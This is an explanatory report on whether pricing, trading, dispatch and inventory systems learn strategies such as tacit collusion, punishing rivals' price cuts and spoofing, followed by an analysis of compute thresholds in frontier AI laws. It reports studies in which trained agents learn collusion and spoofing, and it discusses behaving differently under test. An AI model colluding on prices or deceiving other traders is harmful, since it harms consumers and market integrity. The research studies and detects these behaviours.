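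Both sets of results make sense if training teaches a program how one particular partner reacts, without giving it a general ability to anticipate rivals. That would explain why high prices depend on later consequences during training, as the δ test shows, while the finished program is of little use against one it didn't train with. Programs that two companies trained separately would start out uncoordinated but could still learn to coordinate in live use. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Continued retraining on live data therefore seems to matter more than the software a firm starts with.

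Real markets also allow more than 15 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that raising the number of possible prices from 15 to 200, with the same amount of training, lowered the price index from 0.64 to 0.23, because the programs had more situations to learn about.

### What a program learns from its rival

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, developed a cleaner version of the forced-cut test. They copied a running market, forced a price cut in one copy, and used the same random draws in both, so almost any difference must come from the cut. A firm that only maximizes its current profit will follow 29–44% of a rival's cut, so they counted only a larger response as punishment. Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market met that standard, with a response 1.3 times the size of the cut.

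They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to set prices against different rivals. After training, two copies of each model competed with each other. The table shows the first training run for each set-up. On the profit index, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The last column gives the share of one copy's 10% price cut that the other copy matched.

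| Rival during training | Credit for later profits | Profit index | Share of cut followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Yes | 0.10 | 0% |
| A copy of itself | No | 0.00 | 3% |
| Copies the model's last price | Yes | 0.96 | 0% |
| Undercuts the model | Yes | 0.96 | 100% |
| Undercuts the model | No | 0.08 | 3% |

The last two rows apply the general test for strategy directly. The model learned to match price cuts only when training gave it credit for later profits. The result is fragile, because only four of nine runs with the undercutting rival produced a model that reliably made cheating unprofitable.

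The third and fourth rows have the same profits for different reasons. A model trained against a price-copying rival learned not to undercut, because the rival matched every cut. When the model plays a copy of itself, neither would respond to a cut, so undercutting would be profitable, but neither does it. A regulator who saw only prices and profits couldn't tell this pair from one that punishes price cuts.

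Tran and Yu also tested language models that received instructions but no training in the market. Of the nine models, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the models that wrote about price wars never started one, so a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of a pricing strategy.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, trains on a station's past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as weather, and keeps updating on the results of the prices it sets.

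No public record shows which stations bought such software, so the researchers inferred it from prices, using a method explained in an earlier draft (Assad and colleagues, 2020). They looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

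Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. So the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for its headquarters' decision to adopt, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. They also compared markets with different numbers of competitors. Software that merely predicted demand better should also help stations with no rivals, whereas weaker competition should raise margins only where there are rivals.

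Among stations that adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose only at those with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose when both adopted but didn't change when only one did. Estimates of the increase vary between versions of the study. The 2020 draft estimates 12% for adopters overall and nearly 30% for markets where both stations adopted, while another working paper by Assad and co-authors gives 9% and 28%. The published abstract reports the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, but gives no percentages.

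This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but doesn't show how. The 2020 draft's main evidence for learning is that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after adoption, a lag the published abstract doesn't mention. If owners had installed a rule that matched every price cut, undercutting would have become pointless at once, and we would expect margins to rise quickly. The delay more closely resembles what happened when Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms that hadn't trained together and let them keep learning.

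But the timing doesn't closely match the simulations. A station that changed its price every hour would have 8,760 pricing periods in a year, about 2% of the 400,000 that the algorithms in Calvano and colleagues' simulations typically needed even in the fastest setting. Commercial software could learn faster because it starts from historical data, but that also makes it less comparable to the simulated algorithms.

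People could also have caused the delay. Owners can set goals such as protecting market share, and they may have relaxed these once they trusted the software. The supplier may have changed the product during the year, and the inferred adoption dates could be wrong. Investigators could separate these explanations with logs of each retraining and settings change, but not with price data. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software companies or petrol brands they mention.

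### Amazon's Project Nessie

In at least one alleged case, people designed the strategy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says Amazon had a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, that picked out products whose prices it predicted other online stores would raise if Amazon did. According to the complaint, as quoted in Marianas Variety's *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*, this brought in more than a billion dollars. Amazon replied that the FTC had confused "common retail practices" with anticompetitive conduct and had not identified harm to consumers.

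If the FTC is right, Nessie predicted how others would react, which is one of the four components of strategic capability. This would not count as capability creep, because Nessie was designed to find rivals that would follow its price increases. Tran and Yu's model found a similar opportunity when it trained against a rival that copied its price. An ordinary price-matching rule is enough to sustain an increase, so the rival needs no strategy of its own.

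The courts have not decided whether the FTC's account is correct. Fortune (2024) reports that Judge John H. Chun let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some of the claims that states had added. In March 2025 the court permanently dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's claims about the project, finding that it was not "unconscionable" and that keeping it secret was not deceptive (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*). The trial was first set for October 2026, then moved to March 29, 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*). In October 2026 the two sides were arguing over whether the trial could start on that date (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

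### Traders that hold back

Traders collude by trading less. If two traders know that an asset is worth 1 more than everyone else thinks, their buying pushes the price toward its true value, which reduces the profit for both. In the standard model that Tran and Yu use, competing traders each order 0.71 units, the price rises by 0.67, and each earns 0.24. If they each order only 0.53, the price rises by 0.50 and each earns 0.27. But a trader that then increases its order to 0.80 earns 0.30 and leaves the other with 0.20, so traders face the same dilemma as firms setting prices.

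Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji described two ways Q-learning traders can end up colluding. One is a threat of punishment. If a trader buys aggressively, the price reveals it and the others become aggressive too. This requires little random trading, because otherwise nobody can tell from the price whether someone has cheated.

The other is over-pruning, a learning bias that the traders share. Random trades by other people make some orders look worse than they are. A Q-learner that underestimates an order stops placing it, so it never corrects the estimate. If it overestimates an order, it keeps placing it and soon learns the order's true value. Large orders are the most exposed to random price movements, so traders are especially likely to abandon them. All the traders then place orders that are too small, as they would if they had agreed to collude.

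Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders mostly held back from competing because of a learning error, not a collusive strategy. They moved 86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel level, but when one trader deviated, the other never responded and the deviation was profitable. Traders trained to ignore later profits held back even more. This is strong evidence of a learning error, because ignoring later profits should weaken a real collusive strategy. When Tran and Yu reduced the random trading, they found some punishment, but too little to make deviating unprofitable.

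Prompted language models made different mistakes. Qwen3-8B placed orders that did not depend on how much other trading there was. On a scale where 0 is competitive and 1 is a cartel, it scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. A real cartel would score the same in both. GPT-5.5 scored close to zero in both, as a competitive trader would.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) gives much better evidence of punishment, from a different task. Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. Every sale lowers the price, so each agent gains by selling before the other, but both do better if they spread their sales out. Each agent has access to past prices and its own trades, but not the other's trades. After 40,000 practice rounds, all ten pairs had lower costs than competitive sellers would, though higher than if they had fully cooperated.

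The researchers trained a new agent to exploit the usual selling schedule, then forced one of the original agents to make the new agent's first trade. The other original agent sold more over the next four steps, which lowered the price while the cheating agent still had stock to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, the cheating agent lost more from this response than it could have gained by cheating. Some nearby schedules would have earned the punishing agent more and hurt the cheating agent less, so the response was not the most profitable one available.

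However, the simulated price has almost no random movement, so the agents can detect changes that would be invisible in a real market. An extra sale of 0.1 units, for example, lowers the next price by only a thousandth of one percent. Koulouris and Campajola also tested only one kind of deviation. Given Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results, it would help to know whether the agents respond the same way when a partner sells too little, and whether agents from different pairs punish each other.

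In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated power generators to learn how far above their costs to bid. They ran the training in 18 simulated markets and tested three suspicious markets more closely. In two of these, when one generator began to maximize its immediate profit, its rivals temporarily lowered their bids and made the change unprofitable. In the third, the rivals did not do this, and the generator kept its gains. The researchers attribute the high prices there to congested power lines, which limit how much electricity competitors can deliver.

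Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then retrained the agents with little memory and little weight on later profits. Punishment disappeared in the first two markets, but bids did not generally fall. Much of the high price therefore came from the grid and would have existed without any strategy. They had proposed that a fall in prices after this change would be a sign of collusion, but they ended up counting the loss of punishment as evidence of it instead. Their training method also gave each agent's learning process information about the whole market, which real competitors wouldn't share.

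### Manipulation and market stress

A trading program can also learn to mislead other traders. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd simulated a stock market and trained an agent only to make a profit. It learned to spoof, placing orders it did not intend to complete so that others would see false demand and move the price. Byrd then reduced the agent's reward when a separate program, which he had trained on a hand-written example of spoofing, detected this behaviour. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. This is a simple case of a system learning to change its own future inputs, because the false orders alter the prices at which it later trades.

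The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a similar danger on a larger scale. Trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. They might also learn to collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or noticing it. The Bank presents these as risks in a possible future where firms give advanced trading models more autonomy, and it cites no case of either happening.

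Few trading firms seemed close to this in early 2025, based on what they told the Bank. High-frequency traders and systematic hedge funds used decision trees and neural networks mainly to predict prices, and built these predictions into largely rules-based systems with a person involved. Firms were experimenting with neural networks that choose trades on their own, but many markets have too little good data to train such networks, which can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. A wider survey of UK financial services found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

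A price predictor could still be harmful. As with a ranking system, a firm might keep whichever version earns the most in live trading, which could favour a version that moves prices to the firm's advantage. The Bank's evidence doesn't show whether firms select models this way or how often they retrain them. Unlike a price predictor, the learning agent in most of the experiments above chose its own prices or trades and was rewarded for later outcomes.

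Stress in a market with many algorithms would also be weak evidence that any of them had learned to cause it. Research reviewed in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) found that high-frequency traders worsened the US Flash Crash of May 2010 but did not trigger it. The Bank warns that firms using similar models or data could all sell at once. That could turn a small fall into a large one even if each model sold only to limit its own firm's losses.

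## What have dispatch and warehouse systems learned?

Ride-hailing companies want their software to plan ahead. A trip to the airport determines where the driver will be 40 minutes from now, so software that considers only the current request can leave one district short of cars while drivers sit idle in another. Because dispatch systems are meant to plan over a long horizon, finding that they do so is less notable than it would be for a news feed. It is an open question whether they have also learned strategies that nobody asked for.

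### How a matcher values a future location

Every few seconds, Lyft matches unmatched requests with available drivers in one batch. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example. Driver B is two minutes from a rider, and driver A is three minutes away. A moment later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Sending the nearest free driver as each request arrives takes 12 minutes of driving in total, while waiting for both requests and sending A to the first rider and B to the second takes eight.

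Lyft's matching software gives each possible pair of driver and rider a weight, and a standard optimization method picks the set of pairs with the highest total weight. Engineers used to improve the matcher mostly by choosing better weights, but reinforcement learning has set the weights since 2021.

It does so by estimating V(s), the amount an available driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, V is $225. The weight of a match is the trip's advantage,

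Δ = r + (1 − p)(γᵈ V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p is the chance of cancellation, d is the length of the trip, γ is the discount rate and s′ is the destination. Suppose a driver's current position is worth $100. One trip pays $30 and ends somewhere worth $80, and another pays $24 and ends somewhere worth $95. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the advantages are $10 and $19, so the matcher favours the trip that pays $6 less.

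After each match, the system moves its estimate for the starting point a little toward the fare plus the value of the destination. With a learning rate of 0.1, the $24 trip would raise the estimate from $100 to $101.90. Idle time lowers the estimate. The system makes these updates in real time, whereas earlier systems typically kept the same values for about a week. In Miami, the estimates rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and came back down several days later.

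Lyft builds V from simple factors such as location, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep networks but judged them too opaque to run such a critical system in real time.

### Testing on a whole city

An ordinary A/B test doesn't work for a matcher because if the new version positions drivers better, riders assigned to the old version benefit too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Lyft instead used a switchback test, which turns the new matcher on and off for everyone in a region. In a simplified version of the design, a coin flip decides which of two neighbouring hours gets the new matcher, and the assignment is reversed the following week. Analysts discard data from just before and after each switch.

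Most measures took two or three hours to settle after Lyft switched on the new matcher, because it can move drivers only by assigning them trips that riders have requested. Lyft therefore needed test periods of more than four hours, and the test ran for weeks. The share of requests with no available driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

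Uber uses a similar method in over 400 cities, according to its paper *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*. A deep network estimates the value of a driver's position, and Uber retrains it every week on trips that the previous version helped arrange. In switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%.

Uber's weekly cycle is an example of performative prediction, and it may partly correct itself. If the matcher sends fewer drivers to a district, those who remain should get more work, which raises the district's estimated value. But if riders there give up after long waits, the low estimate could come true. Uber monitors the network's accuracy and automatically relies on it less when accuracy drops, but that check wouldn't catch a forecast that was accurate because the matcher had acted on it.

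In newer designs, the learned model makes more of the decision. *GenMatch* (2026) describes a system that generates matches end to end. Its developers tested it on live traffic in three of DiDi's international cities. DiDi's existing system calculates a weight for each pair and leaves the assignment to an optimizer. Uber is also exploring models that learn the matching policy directly. Engineers can map Lyft's values to see which districts the matcher favours, but a model that generates matches directly doesn't necessarily produce values they could map.

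### Learned stock orders

Amazon's inventory software decides how many units of each product to buy. Deliveries take weeks, so it too has to plan. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to maximize discounted cash flow. Each week's reward is

price × min(demand, stock) − unit cost × units ordered.

The researchers trained the network by replaying past weeks in a simulator. For each week, the simulator calculates what the network would have ordered and what those orders would have earned, using that week's demand and prices, and delivery times drawn from a forecast. Sales records understate demand when a product is out of stock, so the researchers estimate the missing demand from page views. If 80 views of an available product led to eight sales, they count another 20 views while it was out of stock as demand for two more units.

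This method assumes that Amazon's orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or delivery times. Under that assumption, the researchers can use one history to evaluate any policy, and they prove that using four times as many products halves their margin of error. But because the network's orders change only Amazon's stock in training, the network can't learn that, for example, a very large order slows a supplier or leads a rival to raise its price.

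Madeka and colleagues tested the network against Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks on 10,000 products. Stock was about 12% lower (plus or minus 6 percentage points) for products managed by the network, with no significant change in revenue.

A live test includes the effects that the simulator leaves out, so the outer loop could in principle favour a policy that exploits them. But each round of that loop is slow. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), on how Amazon decides whether to launch or roll back supply-chain policies, notes that a change in buying takes weeks to show up in revenue. At 26 weeks per test, running 30 rounds of selection one after another, the number in Krueger and colleagues' simulated feed, would take 15 years.

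Later work has moved in two directions, one of which makes the simulator more realistic. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) considers a retailer with ten units in New York and none in Los Angeles. An order for four units ships from New York, but the same order would have shipped from Los Angeles if the retailer had placed five units in each city. Past records show how orders shipped under the old placement, so the simulator has to predict how they would ship under the new one.

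The other direction is to restrict the policy. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) builds known properties of good ordering rules into Amazon's neural network. Alibaba's *DeepStock* (2026) uses the classical idea of a base stock, a target stock level that each order tops up to. By October 2025 it was managing replenishment for every product on Alibaba's consumer retail platform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that standard reinforcement learning methods are very sensitive to their settings and can produce orders that are hard to interpret. Alibaba adopted these restrictions to make the system work, but they presumably also leave less room for strange strategies.

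### DeepFleet predicts robots but doesn't yet direct them

Amazon's warehouse robots carry shelves and packages across crowded floors, where they can block one another. *DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models that predict the robots' movements. The most accurate has 97 million parameters and was trained on about five million robot-hours of data. It predicts each robot's next action from that robot's recent history and surroundings. A simple simulator then applies the actions and prevents collisions.

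The researchers tested the models on seven warehouse floors over seven days, predicting 60 seconds ahead. Once predicted and actual movements were aligned in time as closely as possible, the top model's predicted positions were off by 8.7 metres on average. Its estimate of the share of time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%, so a true figure of 10% would be estimated at about 9.7% or 10.3%. A model that treated the floor as an image was off by 187%.

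DeepFleet is trained to reproduce what robots did, whether or not it was efficient, so its training doesn't reward planning. Its developers hope to use it later for routing and rescheduling. They estimate that a billion-parameter version would need about 10²² FLOP, or a few weeks on a small cluster.

When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said DeepFleet would make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient, but the technical paper reports no live test that would support this figure. If Amazon starts routing robots with DeepFleet's forecasts, later versions of the model will train on traffic that earlier versions shaped, creating the same kind of loop as with Uber's matcher.

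### Uber drivers' pay in the UK

Companies mostly report benefits from their own tests. Drivers' records are less favourable, but they reflect pay as a whole, not just the effect of the system that matches drivers to trips. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to obtain Uber's records on 258 UK drivers under data protection law. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

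Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20%, later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended it to the rest of the UK. An algorithm now sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The table compares the year before the change with the year after. Pay is adjusted for inflation and shown before drivers' costs.

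| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |

The two pay figures imply that the share of time drivers were busy fell from about 60% to about 53%. If that share had stayed the same, hourly pay would have fallen by about 66p, so roughly four fifths of the drop came from extra waiting. Drivers blamed a recruitment drive. A change in who was driving can't explain the whole drop, though, because 93 of the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years also earned less per hour.

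Uber now takes a larger share of expensive trips, so it could keep more money while its mean share stayed at 25%. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that what Uber keeps per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The £8.47 figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic, because Uber's records lacked usable fares for the following year.

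Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said drivers can see what a trip will pay before accepting it, and that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The stable average matches the audit's mean but doesn't address the point about expensive trips.

People at Uber chose to end the fixed commission and let an algorithm set fares and pay separately. But the records don't show whether the larger share Uber takes of expensive fares was a rule someone wrote, the predictable result of an objective someone set, or a pattern the system learned on its own. Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing even on pay and waiting times, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Their sample also consists of volunteers, who may have had more trouble with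 Uber than most drivers.

One of their tests gives mixed evidence about when Uber's pricing rule changed. They trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and below 0 for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, and models trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. An abrupt break followed by stability looks more like a decision than like capability creep. But models trained on 2019 trips also scored 0.83 on 2024 trips, which shouldn't happen if the new system had made old patterns useless. Something else, such as a change in how Uber recorded trips, may explain part of the break.

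To tell a decision from a policy the system learned, investigators would need the pricing system's objective, retraining dates and past versions. A driver's personal data includes none of these. The EU Platform Work Directive, covered in a later section, requires platforms to tell workers more about such systems.

### Is there evidence of anything beyond planning?

Lyft's switchback test is close to the general test for planning. Turning off the value function removes the credit for later earnings, and service was worse in the hours when it was off. There is much less public evidence on the other three components of strategic capability.

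These systems mostly treat people's reactions as averages. If drivers who reach a certain suburb tend to log off, Lyft's estimate for that suburb falls, but the matcher has no model of what drivers would do under a policy they had never experienced. Amazon's inventory network treats rivals' price changes as events that its own decisions don't affect. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) describes the system that comes closest to anticipating reactions. In it, a second network forecasts the internal capacity charges that would keep a learned buying policy within its limits. This network predicts how another system will respond, but engineers built it to do that. None of the companies' accounts reports a test of whether a matcher has learned to respond to a competing platform, which would be the equivalent of pricing programs learning to collude.

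Dispatch systems change their own future inputs, because their job is to move drivers. It would be worse if they also trained drivers to accept bad offers. Some drivers told Binns and colleagues they suspected that rejecting jobs brought them fewer offers, and one said this was "indirectly forcing the driver to accept". Drivers whose hourly pay held up under dynamic pricing tended to accept slightly more offers. This may be because rejecting jobs leads to fewer offers, or simply because drivers who get better offers accept more of them. Uber could find out by randomly varying what it offers to drivers with similar records. Its chief executive told investors in 2024 that it aimed to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour, so some personal targeting would be company policy rather than something the system learned on its own.

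None of these sources reports a dispatch or warehouse system that avoids checks by behaving differently under test. Switchback tests can miss slow-acting harm even while they are running, because both versions of the matcher take turns with the same drivers, a few hours at a time. If the new version slowly wore drivers out and some quit after a month, both versions would lose them equally, and the test would show no difference. Detecting that harm would require comparing whole cities over several months.

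## Would frontier AI laws cover a ranking or trading model?

Lawmakers wrote the newest AI safety laws with chatbots in mind. Whether those laws also cover a feed, an ad auction or a trading desk depends mainly on compute thresholds and class tests. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A class test requires a model to be of a certain kind, such as general-purpose, before any duty applies. The largest ranking models probably exceed some of the compute thresholds, but few if any would pass a class test.

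### What each law covers

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because that is hard to check, the European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it will usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The draft threshold was 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its smaller reference models, trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research,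 were unrepresentative.

A model that meets both parts of the rule is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. An exceptionally general model can still count as general-purpose even if it doesn't meet the rule.

The guidelines don't mention ranking or trading, but they include two similar examples, a chess program and a weather model, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. Both fall outside the rules because they do narrow jobs and don't generate language or images. GEM, Meta's central ads model, estimates how likely someone is to respond to an ad, and a trading model produces a forecast or an order, so the same reasoning excludes them however much compute they use.

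The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact. A pure ranking model isn't general-purpose, so it can't enter this category even if it has a billion users. The guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

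California's SB 53 has a higher compute threshold and a stricter test for which models it covers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

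GEM probably doesn't meet the legal definition of a foundation model, although Meta calls it one. A model must meet every condition in the definition, and Meta designed GEM to predict responses to ads, which is hard to describe as generality of output. GEM's data on ads and user behaviour might still count as broad, and Meta does adapt what GEM learns for hundreds of other models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, use the most advanced technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The systems don't have to be general-purpose, so a very large ranking model might qualify, depending on how regulators interpret "risk".

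The United States has no equivalent federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, has the same 10²⁶ threshold and three-part class test as SB 53. It would let regulators raise the threshold but not lower it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft, also has a section on frontier AI.

The executive branch has a separate, voluntary framework based on an executive order of June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so its exact scope is unclear. Whatever its scope, the framework would be hard to apply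 to a ranking model that a company updates every few minutes and never releases.

### How the class test entered state law

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, did not limit its coverage to particular types of model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analyses the bill as it stood in June 2024. The bill covered any AI model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It defined AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and a ranking model fits that definition well.

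The committee probably wasn't thinking of ranking models. Its analysis describes the bill as a check on "powerful, generally-capable models" and, like the committee's 2025 background paper, classes Netflix's suggestions as predictive AI. The bill's wording was broader than that purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill* says New York's RAISE Act grew out of the lessons from that failure.

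The RAISE Act began with nearly the same scope. It covered any AI model that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million (Willkie, 2025).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. Enforcement will start in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York therefore seems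 to have got its class test by copying California, rather than by deciding that large predictive models were safe.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Class test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | General-purpose |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | General-purpose |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Above 10²⁶ and $100 million | None |
| RAISE Act, original | Above 10²⁶ and $100 million | None |
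| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Foundation model |
| RAISE Act, amended | Above 10²⁶ | Foundation model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ | Foundation model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | None, but conditions on technology and risk |

### How soon would a model like GEM pass the thresholds?

Meta doesn't publish GEM's total training compute. It reports "several thousand" chips and 20–25% utilization, but not the type of chip or how long GEM has been training. The figures below are therefore an original estimate for a model like GEM. They use the Commission's formula for compute:

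C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilization. Suppose a model trains on 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is about right for a recent Nvidia data-centre chip at 16-bit precision. At 20% utilization, the chips together perform 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. If training never paused, the model's training compute would pass 10²³ FLOP in about 15 hours, 10²⁵ in about 64 days and 10²⁶ in about 21 months.

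| Chips | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization | Time to 10²³ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 15 hours | 64 days | 21 months |
| 4,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 12 hours | 51 days | 17 months |
| 2,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 31 hours | 129 days | 42 months |
| 8,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 6 hours | 26 days | 8 months |
| 4,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 8 hours | 32 days | 11 months |

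The last row is there because Meta does some of GEM's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which doubles a chip's peak speed, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If GEM's fourfold annual growth continued, the model in the first row would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months instead of 21. But training only half the time would double every figure in the table.

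Such a model would easily pass the EU's thresholds under any of these assumptions, so only the class test excludes it. The 10²⁶ threshold is harder to pass. The model in the first row would need about 62 million chip-hours to reach it, which would cost more than $100 million if a chip rents for more than about $1.62 an hour. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act might therefore have eventually covered GEM, if all of its training counted toward one total.

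Trading, pricing and logistics models are mostly far smaller. Amazon's planned billion-parameter version of DeepFleet would need about a tenth of the training compute set by the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³ operations. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment had tables of only 3,375 numbers. By a rough count, training a pair of them took on the order of 10⁸ operations, a million billionth of that threshold. Training compute is therefore a poor guide to which of these systems might learn a strategy.

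### Does compute add up across retrainings?

Under the EU guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run. Anything the same provider later does to the model is part of that lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. A provider that initially estimates training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists. If a new model starts from an older model's weights, the compute used to produce them counts too.

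With a billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, each retraining cycle of Netflix's recommender takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. If each cycle started from the previous weights, the total would pass 10²³ in the ninth cycle. Starting from random weights would arguably create a new model each time and reset the count to zero. The recommender would probably still fail the class test, but a company with a more general model could face the same question of whether to add up compute across cycles.

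Retraining a model from random weights would reset its compute count under the law, but the new model could still learn earlier versions' behavior from their logs, as in the video feed example.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run plus those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" by the developer. Operations from continuous training of the same weights would therefore probably add up, although the law doesn't mention retraining from scratch. Under the vetoed SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model. A model like GEM would reach that total in about six months at its estimated training speed, so the bill could have required a new risk assessment roughly twice a year.

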